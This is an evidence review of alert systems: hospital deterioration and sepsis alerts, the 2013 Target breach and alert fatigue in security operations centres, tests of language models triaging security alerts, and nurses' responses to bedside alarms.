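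The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the events it counted. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, the icon group would have lost some dying patients. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, that the researchers tested CONCERN largely where they had developed it. The result is impressive for an icon that requires no response, but hospitals elsewhere need to replicate it.

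### SCREEN: a simple rule that staff had to acknowledge

The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia tested a much simpler sepsis alert based on qSOFA, a fixed rule that checks for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion.

The trial covered 45 wards in five hospitals. At first the software recorded its alerts without showing them to anyone. It then began showing them on five more wards every two months, in random order. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse (who runs the shift) and the medical team. The bedside nurse and a doctor both had to acknowledge it.

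*Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts. The analysis covered 60,055 patients, 29,442 of them in the screening group. The result is some of the best evidence that an alert can save lives, and the alert did not use machine learning.

The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so COVID-19 arrived while most wards still had no visible alerts. The result therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for changes over time. Screening may also have done some harm. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* lists possible overuse of antibiotics, more kidney replacement therapy and more infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment.

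### A warning from heart tracings, and two alerts that made no difference

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial in Taiwan of a neural network that uses an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. When the estimated risk was high, the software warned the patient's doctor. The trial randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction in mortality runs from 1% to 30%, so the true benefit could be very small.

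Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk tracings, whose risk of death was 31% lower. If the warnings work, the benefit should appear in this group, because the warnings were about these patients and they received more intensive care than similar patients in the other group. A large benefit among patients with low-risk tracings would have been harder to explain. Taj and colleagues nevertheless treat the concentration of benefit in the high-risk group as a reason for caution.

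Two other randomised trials found no benefit. In one of them, *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested CoMET, a system that displays each patient's risk of deterioration on a screen. They planned for about 10,400 admissions to a heart ward over 20 months, and randomised groups of beds every two months. The main measure was hours free of events such as an emergency transfer to intensive care. The display, which Kim and colleagues describe as passive, did not improve outcomes. Since the beds were on one floor, the same nurses may have cared for both groups, which could have hidden a small benefit.

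The REVEAL-HF trial gave hospital staff an estimate of each heart failure patient's risk of dying within a year. According to The Hospitalist, 38.9% of patients in the alert group died or returned to hospital within 12 months, compared with 39.3% of the others. MDedge's *EHRs have no impact on inpatient heart failure clinical choices or outcomes* reports that the alert made no apparent difference to treatment either. A doctor who learns that a patient has a 30% chance of dying within a year may not know how to change the patient's immediate care.

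### Comparing prompt responders with slow ones

Many of the best-known results come from studies without random assignment. In one, a machine-learned sepsis alert system called TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five American hospitals, and a doctor or nurse was meant to confirm each alert. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis who were flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

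All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt responses with slow or missing ones. Staff may respond sooner when a case is clear or a shift is quiet, and either could also affect whether the patient survives.

Suppose the alert has no effect, and 10% of patients die on quiet shifts and 14% on busy ones. Both kinds of shift have the same number of patients, but staff promptly confirm 80% of alerts on quiet shifts and 40% on busy ones. The death rate would still be lower after a prompt confirmation, at 11.3% compared with 13.0% otherwise. The TREWS researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but medical records may not show how busy a shift was. Taj and colleagues rate the risk of bias as serious.

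*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, an earlier study of a Korean alert, has the same weakness and a more serious one. It compared patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with patients whom they did not. Cardiac arrests were about half as common in the first group (1.06% against 2.07%). But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before staff could respond, would have been counted in the second group, so the rates could differ even if responding had no effect.

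### Comparing before with after

COMPOSER is a neural network that screens emergency department patients for sepsis and makes no prediction when a patient's data are too unlike its training data. Its alert prompts the nurse to record a response and, where needed, tell a doctor. At two American departments, the death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model predicted from earlier months, a relative fall of 17%. The study of 6,217 patients had no comparison group from the same period, so another change in care could explain the fall.

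About 80% of COMPOSER's alerts were false, but they took up little of nurses' time because each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month. Patients received antibiotics sooner only when the nurse answered that they would tell a doctor immediately. This supports the idea that the nurse's response matters, although nurses may have chosen that answer for the clearest cases.

CHARTWatch, at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto, uses more than 100 items from a patient's record. After a high-risk alert, senior staff assess the patient right away and nurses check on them every one to two hours, according to the University of Toronto's *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent*. Among 4,023 patients admitted after the system began, 1.6% died without having been in palliative care, compared with 2.1% of 9,626 earlier patients. For a group of 4,023 patients, that difference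 amounts to about 20 deaths.

The share of patients who became high-risk also fell, from 17% to 12%. The alert cannot easily explain this, because staff receive it only once a patient is high-risk. The later patients may have been less ill. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, note that the study also compared the general medicine ward with wards that had no alerts, which gives some protection against changes that affected the whole hospital. The comparison does not help if only the mix of patients on the general medicine ward changed.

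The health care company Kaiser Permanente could make a stronger comparison because it introduced its alert at 19 hospitals at different times. Patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals already using the system were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals still waiting for it. The order was not random, so better-prepared hospitals may have gone first.

### The Epic index at 11 New Jersey hospitals

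RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reported that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 of its hospitals began using the Epic Deterioration Index. The study covered 23,132 patients with scores above 60 (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). The system automatically alerted rapid response teams, the critical care staff who come to the ward when a patient deteriorates. The share of high-risk stays in which a team was called rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

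The raw death rates imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, but the health system reports an 18% fall after adjusting for patients' risk. Part of the raw improvement therefore came from a change in the patients. Closer monitoring could also have lowered the death rate in the high-risk group by changing who was counted in it. If nurses began taking readings more often, they would have caught more brief spikes in the score, which would have added less seriously ill patients to the group.

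The extra visits alone are unlikely to explain the improvement. The team visited about 12 more of every 100 high-risk patients, and an 18% fall in the odds of death means about three fewer deaths per 100. The visits would have had to save more than one in four of those extra patients. Earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway and the staff training that came with the system may also have helped. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

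### Just above and just below the threshold

Stanford Hospital tested the same index with a regression-discontinuity study, which compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If the alert goes off at 65, a patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is probably about as ill as one whose score peaks at 65.1, but only the second patient's staff receive it, almost as if by chance.

In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of the alert threshold of 65. They fitted one line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another to those above it, giving more weight to patients closest to 65. The risk of a bad outcome normally rises with the score, so the lines slope upwards. If the alert helps, the risk should drop suddenly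 at 65. For instance, if the line for scores below 65 reaches the threshold at a 30% risk and the line for scores above it starts there at 20%, the estimated effect is a reduction of ten percentage points.

When the alert went off at Stanford, the patient's nurse and doctor were supposed to meet and work through a checklist of possible causes, but they did not have to take any particular action afterwards. The share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest fell by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). For deaths, the estimate was a drop of 0.4 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point drop to a 5.6-point rise, so the study cannot show whether the alert saved lives.

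The researchers checked that age and other illnesses did not jump at the threshold. They also found no significant drop in outcomes before the hospital introduced the alert. These checks make the result more believable than a before-and-after comparison. But the result became statistically uncertain when they included patients more than nine points from the threshold, and it provides little evidence about patients with much higher scores.

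The main outcome also depends partly on what staff decide to do. A nurse and doctor who have just discussed a patient may see no need for a rapid response call, whether or not the patient is better. The New Jersey health system presented an increase in these calls as part of how its programme saved lives. Only outcomes such as death or cardiac arrest allow a fair comparison of the two programmes.

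At the threshold Stanford chose, precision and recall were both about 20% in its earlier tests. With that recall, staff would have had no alert for about four out of five deteriorating patients.

### Who receives the alert, and what happens next

| Programme | Who receives the alert | Expected response | Random assignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | Nurses and medical team | Nurse and doctor acknowledge it | Yes | Fewer deaths |
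| CONCERN | All the patient's nurses and doctors | None set | Yes | Fewer deaths |
| Heart-tracing alert | The responsible doctor | Doctor decides | Yes | Fewer deaths |
| CoMET | Staff who look at the display | None set | Yes | No benefit |
| REVEAL-HF | Staff treating the patient | None set | Yes | No benefit |
| Kaiser Permanente | Nurses at a remote centre | They review it and contact the rapid response team | No | Fewer deaths |
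| COMPOSER | The patient's nurse | Nurse records a response and tells a doctor if needed | No | Fewer deaths |
| CHARTWatch | Doctors and nurses | Prompt assessment and frequent checks | No | Fewer deaths |
| New Jersey | Rapid response team | Team assesses the patient | No | Fewer deaths |
| Stanford | The patient's nurse and doctor | Joint discussion with a checklist | No | Fewer escalations, deaths unclear |

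The programmes that named a responder and set out a next step mostly reported fewer deaths. These two features could plausibly be what makes alerts work. Kaiser's remote nurses, for example, can dismiss false alerts before they interrupt anyone on the ward, which should also reduce the fatigue that bedside monitors cause.

But most of these programmes were tested without random assignment, so weaker study designs may partly explain their results. Among the five randomised trials in the table, only SCREEN required staff to respond. CONCERN and the heart-tracing alert reduced deaths without this requirement, while CoMET and REVEAL-HF did not improve outcomes. CONCERN, which only showed an icon on a list, is the clearest exception to the pattern.

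An alert's content may matter as much as who receives it. A red CONCERN icon can show a doctor that a nurse is worried now, and the heart-tracing alert identified patients whom doctors could move to closer care. REVEAL-HF gave a one-year risk with no obvious next step. But this difference does not explain why CoMET failed, because CoMET also warned of deterioration that staff could have acted on.

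In an American trial, a software alert prompted a phone call to the charge nurse, who then started the hospital's usual sepsis checks. Kosmidis and colleagues report that the death rate was 12.4 percentage points lower than with the existing alert. The trial had only 142 patients, so the difference amounts to about nine deaths, and the true effect is probably much smaller.

To find out how much the response matters, researchers would need to give the same alert to two groups of wards and require a set response in only one of them. None of the trials in the table did this.

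### What VITAL-MD can show

VITAL-MD, a Korean trial of the cardiac arrest alert from the earlier study, tests whether software can help without extra staff or new rules. The alert, DeepCARS, uses only pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature to estimate the risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Four hospitals that had never used DeepCARS switched to it from their usual early warning scores, in random order, between April 2025 and March 2026. Kim and colleagues expect the main results in 2027.

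After an alert, the rapid response team reviews the patient, but the ward's doctors do not have to change anything. Each hospital set its threshold to produce about as many alerts as its old system, so any improvement should not come simply from interrupting staff more often. The software mutes repeat alerts about the same patient until the next day, which carries the same risk that the Tufts sepsis study found with eight-hour muting.

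The trial measures how often patients who cross the threshold have a cardiac arrest on the ward. The researchers planned for about 7,000 such patients among some 73,000 admissions. They assumed 6.7% would have a cardiac arrest under usual care and the alert would prevent 40% of those arrests.

Both assumptions look optimistic. In the earlier study, only 2.07% of flagged patients in the usual-care group had a cardiac arrest. At that rate, VITAL-MD would record less than a third of the planned number of arrests and could miss a real benefit. With only four hospitals, an unusual few months at one could also affect the result. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software, although random assignment limits how much that could influence the comparison.

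A clear fall in cardiac arrests would be good evidence that a better score can help in hospitals that did not develop it, even when ward doctors are free to ignore the alert. If arrests do not fall, the score might be no better than the ones it replaced, doctors might not have acted on it, or the trial might have been too small. The researchers are recording what staff do after each alert, which should help to separate the first two explanations.

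## Computer security: the 2013 Target breach and the analyst's alert queue

Security analysts who dismiss an alert may never find out whether it was the start of a break-in, or may hear about it from the police weeks later, whereas doctors usually find out within days whether a patient had sepsis.

These analysts work in security operations centres, which watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack. According to *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a centre usually collects records of traffic through firewalls, findings from antivirus programs, and logs from servers and operating systems. Central software puts these into one format, adds context such as which machines have known weaknesses, and raises an alert when a record or combination of records matches a rule.

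First-tier analysts either close an alert or escalate it to more experienced colleagues, who investigate further. A closed alert may get no second look, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*.

### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

A signature is a description of a known attack, such as a piece of text that appears in it. Signature detection works well for attacks that have already been studied, but the signatures need constant updating. A broad signature catches more variants of an attack but also flags more harmless activity. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sells drop tables, apparently a kind of folding side table. Every sale set off an alert for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data.

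Anomaly detection instead compares each user, machine or program with its own usual behaviour. Axelsson notes that it can catch new kinds of attack and employees who misuse their legitimate access, neither of which is easy to describe in a signature. But its model of normal behaviour has to stay accurate while computer systems change all the time.

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on recordings from a water treatment testbed, a type of industrial control system, with thresholds that flagged 1% of the normal training data. On later normal data, four of the five flagged about 80% of all moments. Operators can retrain a detector on recent data to reduce these false alarms, but the new model may then learn an attack as normal. Updating the description of normal raised the AUROC in four of 15 combinations of detector and dataset and lowered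 it in the other 11.

### The alerts at Target

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with contact details for up to 70 million customers. The main public account is *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff wrote it from press reports and outside experts' analyses before Target had finished examining its systems.

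The attackers stole a login from a refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. They then put software on the tills to copy card details, and more software on a server to send the details out of the company.

| Date in 2013 | Attackers | Target's software and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Enter the network | |
| About 28 November | Finish testing their software on a few tills | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
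| 30 November | Have infected most tills, and install the software for sending data out | FireEye detection software raises its first urgent alerts about the same server |
| 2–3 December | Update that software twice and start sending data out | FireEye raises more alerts |
| 12 December | | The Justice Department tells Target about the breach |
| 15 December | Lose their foothold | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malicious software |

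Target had bought the FireEye system for $1.6 million months earlier. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts at Target's centre in Bangalore picked up its alert and escalated it to the centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. FireEye could also have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

The first FireEye alerts came about two days before card data began to leave the company and 12 days before the Justice Department called. That was enough time to examine one server. Deleting the malware might only have delayed the theft, since the attackers were still inside the network and could have installed it again. To stop them, staff would also have had to find out how it got there.

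### What remains disputed

Advisen's *Target Missed Chances to Prevent Massive Data Breach* (2014) reported that John Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, told the Senate the company was assessing "whether different judgments may have led to different outcomes". He did not say that the decisions had been wrong. Target's officials testified that they did not know of the breach until 12 December, which is compatible with the earlier alerts if the people who saw them judged them harmless.

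Whether that judgement was careless depends on how many similar alerts the analysts were getting. The FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee staff thought that analysts might have taken it for a false alert if the system went off often. The staff gave no figure for how often it did. Ignoring the alert was a serious failure if the system raised only one like it a month, but almost any team would have missed some if there were hundreds a day.

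Turning off automatic deletion was probably more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Alahmadi and colleagues say most centres avoid automatic responses because a false alert could trigger one that shuts down something the business needs.

Both accounts of the FireEye alerts rely on the same *Bloomberg Businessweek* investigation, so they are not independent evidence. It is unclear how the attackers got from a contractor's login to the tills, or how they reached the contact details. Experts disagreed about the software on the tills, which a McAfee director called "absolutely unsophisticated" and a Homeland Security official called "incredibly sophisticated". This matters less than it seems, because Target's tools did detect the attack.

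### Axelsson's argument and today's networks

Axelsson had argued 13 years earlier that false alerts, rather than missed attacks, would limit intrusion detection. He imagined an office network with a million log records and two attempted break-ins a day. Most alerts on that network would be real only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless record in 100,000.

He then compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors, including all the anomaly detectors he looked at, had false-alert rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alerts would be true. The best signature detector came close to the requirement, but the signature detectors' recall fell sharply on attacks they had not seen before.

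The argument rests on assumptions that Axelsson called subjective. His assumption about the volume of data has held up, and he correctly predicted that faster computers would produce more. Large organisations now generate millions of security events a day.

The assumption of one or two attempted break-ins a day has not held up, at least for networks open to the internet. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million alerts from four years at a real centre. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) summarises their results as 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 27% concerned failed attacks and 0.01% concerned successful ones. That makes thousands of alerts a day about failed attacks and roughly two to 13 about successful ones. The base rate is therefore as low as Axelsson feared only for successful attacks.

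He also treated each event separately, but many centres now add up weak signs about the same person or machine and alert an analyst only when the total is high. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) cites one centre that says this raised the share of alerts that were true from 7% to 33%.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured the effect in a simulated company network. Signatures found 73% of attacks but produced 4,640 false alerts a day. When limited to 100 false alerts a day, they found only 1%. A method that combined signals and gave more weight to rare ones found 49% with no more than ten false alerts a day. Grouping signals reduces the base-rate problem but does not remove it. When the simulated network grew tenfold, the share of attacks the method found within the ten-alert limit halved.

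Axelsson's last assumption was that most people would lose faith in a system if half its alerts were false. He based this on studies of plant operators because he found no experiments on security staff. Analysts today work with a much higher share of false alerts. One who answered Alahmadi and colleagues' survey found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated. Axelsson was therefore too pessimistic about whether people would keep investigating alerts, but he may not have been too pessimistic about how carefully they would do it.

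### Alerts that are wrong and alerts that are harmless

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, then interviewed 21 in seven centres, mostly for about an hour each. They asked how analysts decide whether an alert is real, and had them talk through an invented incident. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. Eighteen said that software could not do the first analysis alone.

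The title comes from one analyst, who said that 99% of alerts were false positives but "we still have to look at them". The figure is an impression, not a measurement, and interviewees used "false positive" for two different things. One is a false alarm, where the tool is wrong and nothing relevant happened. The other is what one interviewee called a benign trigger, where the tool correctly finds what its rule describes but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For instance, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will keep producing alerts at a company that knowingly runs old software. Most of the 99% seemed to be benign triggers.

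A better detector can reduce false alarms but not benign triggers, because the information that would explain a benign trigger is not in the detector's data. Alerts about planned satellite manoeuvres persist for the same reason. One team investigated a large flow of data from a customer to another company, then learned that the customer had just bought that company. Another investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

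The distinction also affects how accurate a tool appears. In the figures from Yang and colleagues, 49% of alerts were benign triggers and 27% were failed attacks. The software was therefore right at least 76% of the time if judged by the wording of its rules, but only once in 10,000 alerts if judged by whether somebody had broken in.

Engineers often deal with benign triggers by adding an exception to the rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that these exceptions accumulate and persist. An exception made for one old server may therefore still hide alerts long after the reason for it has gone.

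The researchers relied on managers they already knew to pass on the survey and arrange the interviews. Most of the centres were British, and most served the security industry. The study is good evidence of how analysts reason about alerts, but its sample makes it poor evidence of how common each kind of alert is. The counts from Yang and colleagues are better evidence of frequency, although they come from a single centre.

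### Why vendors' figures deserve less weight

Security companies publish much more precise numbers. Bitdefender's *Every Hour SOCs Run, 15 Minutes Are Wasted on False Positives* takes its figures from a survey by the Ponemon Institute and Devo, another security company. The loss may well be real, since it fits what analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues. But few people time their work on false alerts, and the total depends on whether they count benign triggers. Companies that sell a remedy also have a reason to publicise a high figure.

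Expel's *How do you reduce false positives in SOC operations?* (2026) reports that the company had written or improved 75.6% of the detections it monitored in 2025. This figure does not measure how often those detection rules were right.

### Language models that draft a verdict

Language models can gather evidence about an alert and suggest how to handle it. Analysts first used them mainly as assistants. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a ten-month study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The most common use, at 31%, was understanding or writing computer commands.

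The most detailed evidence of a model that investigates whole alerts comes from the security centre of a large American university. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months at the centre, where two of the researchers worked as first-tier analysts and built an AI companion. The companion looks up the addresses in an alert, finds the machine and its owner, and drafts a report. It can read the centre's systems but not change them, and an analyst has to close the alert.

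Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts over about three months. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per alert. This saving is uncertain because it is based on analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand.

Analysts used the companion on only three alerts in the first four weeks, because its drafts described search results in words and analysts could not tell a real result from an invented one without repeating the search. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page it looked up. The model wrote only text and could not fake an image, so analysts could check a claim at a glance. They used the companion on another 105 alerts in the next two months.

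They kept at least part of the draft in 91% of cases but its verdict in only 67%. The published totals are enough to work out how every verdict changed:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst: harmless | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Many of the changes came from local knowledge. Fifteen of the alerts that analysts changed from uncertain to harmless involved the same service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Its use is suspicious in many companies but ordinary among students. In one of the seven outright disagreements, the companion was clearly wrong because it reported malicious software on the machine that was only an example in the alert's reference notes. The researchers considered the other six matters of judgement.

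The first row is the most important for safety. Analysts overturned many warnings but accepted all 38 drafts that called an alert harmless. Those drafts could plausibly all have been correct, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, so the study cannot show whether the companion and the analyst ever missed the same attack.

People also make mistakes without a model. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of a security operations centre reviewed real alerts from that centre. They judged 83% of the alerts correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. A reviewer would therefore learn little from asking the person or the model to explain a closed alert, unless the evidence is attached.

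### How often models close real attacks

*Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (Saju and Azim, 2026) reports a larger time saving, with average handling time in working security operations centres falling from hours to under ten minutes, but it gives less information about errors. In a test on 20,000 log entries, 40% of them critical, its detector was 82.8% accurate and had a false-alert rate of 12%. These figures imply that it missed a quarter of the critical entries. If only one entry in 1,000 were critical and the error rates stayed the same, about one alert in 160 would be true.

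Newer models classify alerts very well when a test gives them the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified all 50 real attacks in a set of 100 alerts and 46 of the 50 harmless ones. The task is harder when the model has to decide what to look for.

In a test, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity with 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. They tried five common ways of organising a model's investigation, all with GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The best method wrongly closed 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst 70%.

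The models' main mistake was to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, when it may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place. One version closed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30% when a search returned something. Asking the model to review its own decision made things worse. In one version, the review corrected 16 errors but introduced 79. The models also did not consistently search harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though only escalated alerts get a second look.

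The researchers then built a system in which one model proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides. The system may close an alert only if it has found positive evidence that the activity is harmless or has searched thoroughly. It wrongly closed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

That is a very large improvement, but they designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, so it may do worse on new ones. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, in which attackers look for weaknesses. Only two alerts came from an intruder gaining extra privileges, which is far more serious, so the test provides little evidence of how well the system handles the alerts that matter most.

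Canale found a similar pattern in the simulated network. A language model removed 90% of the false alerts it saw, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. The remedy was a fixed policy that sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close others only when it is at least 90% confident. Under this policy, Gemini 4 wrongly dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulations and four in three more. The whole system still found only 57% to 61% of attacks, mostly because others were missed before they reached the model. It found 17% of attacks of kinds that weren't used to tune it.

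### From a long queue to a silent dismissal

Suppose a centre gets 10,000 alerts a day, one of which concerns a real break-in. A model closes 90% of the harmless alerts and 35% of the real ones. Analysts then get about 1,000 alerts a day, and one in 1,540 is real.

This could be a great improvement. If the analysts had time for only 1,000 alerts and picked them at random, they would see 10% of the real ones, compared with 65% when they use the model.

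But the remaining losses are harder to notice. Everyone can see a backlog of 9,000 unread alerts, and a manager can use it to argue for more staff or better rules. Once the model has closed them, the queue looks under control. Because 99.996% of the closed alerts are harmless, almost any summary of the model's accuracy will also look excellent.

Random checks would be a slow way to reveal the problem. Only one closed alert in about 25,700 is real, so an analyst who rechecked 100 a day would come across one every 257 days on average, and would still have to recognise it. Managers would learn more by staging harmless test attacks and counting how many reach a person. This measures recall directly, but only for the kinds of attack they think to stage.

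An attack that sets off several alerts gives a security centre more chances to catch it, but a model is likely to make the same mistake on similar alerts. If its errors were independent, a model that closed 35% of real alerts would close all three in a group about 4% of the time, and the true figure is probably higher. Target's staff had alerts on at least three occasions and acted on none of them. The analysts in Bangalore had escalated one, so investigators could later see that a person had considered it worth attention. If a model had closed that alert first, no analyst would have seen it.

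## How people respond to alerts that are often wrong

The effect of alert volume on a security analyst is hard to measure, because nobody knows what the same analyst would have done with fewer alerts. Hospital wards provide more direct evidence, since a camera can record when a bedside monitor sounds and when a nurse arrives. In laboratories, researchers can also control how often an alert is wrong.

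### Bedside alarms in five intensive care units

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The 461 patients' monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse with two patients would hear one of their alarms about every four minutes.

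Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heartbeat produced only a faint signal on most of the monitor's channels, accounted for 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, so were about 80% of the other patients' alarms.

Most true alarms did not require treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm, 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, were true. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Studies of nurses therefore often count useless alarms, both false ones and true ones that need no action.

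Some of the causes resemble those in refineries. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute and the alarm limit was 130, but nobody raised the limit. The resulting alarms, together with repeated alarms about an irregular rhythm that staff already knew about, averaged 211 an hour for six days. Better software could also have prevented many false alarms. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, the heartbeat was visible on at least one of the seven channels the monitor recorded.

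Drew and colleagues also describe a widely reported death at another hospital. The patient's monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms before the cardiac arrest, but no one working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The case is a reason to take alarm fatigue seriously, but it does not show how often fatigue delays a response.

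### Do nurses slow down after useless alarms?

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward were useless. The researchers also timed how long nurses took to look in on a patient when a potentially serious alarm sounded and no staff were in the room.

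| Useless alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Intensive care: time to answer 50% of alarms | Intensive care: 90% | Ward: 50% | Ward: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the typical response became much slower as useless alarms increased. On the ward, the typical response barely changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The top category in intensive care contains only 27 alarms, so its figures are rough.

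Alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation for this pattern. A restless child who keeps dislodging a sensor will set off many useless alarms, and a nurse who has just seen that child may reasonably finish another task before responding. Nurses may also be busiest when their patients' alarms are most frequent. The study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the number of alarms and see whether response times changed too.

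Bonafide's next study was larger and could adjust for more of these differences. It covered 38 nurses and 100 children on one unit. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms, or 0.4%, needed action. This time, the number of useless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times. Several other things did:

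| Circumstance | Median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a life-threatening heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse has only one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two |
| Nurse has less than a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with more |
| An earlier alarm from this patient needed action | 5.5 min | 10.7 min if none did |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

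Many of these delays look like sensible judgements. A parent in the room can call for help, for example, and a patient who has already had one emergency is more likely to have another. The slower responses of experienced nurses could mean that years of false alarms have worn them down, or that they have learned which alarms can wait. Nurses also became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

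When an alarm did need action, nurses responded in under a minute on average. "Their intuition was correct," Bonafide told HealthDay, and the delays put none of the 100 patients in danger. But the study included only 50 important alarms, too few to rule out rare mistakes. If nurses dangerously neglected one important alarm in 100, a study of this size would still have a 60% chance of including no such case.

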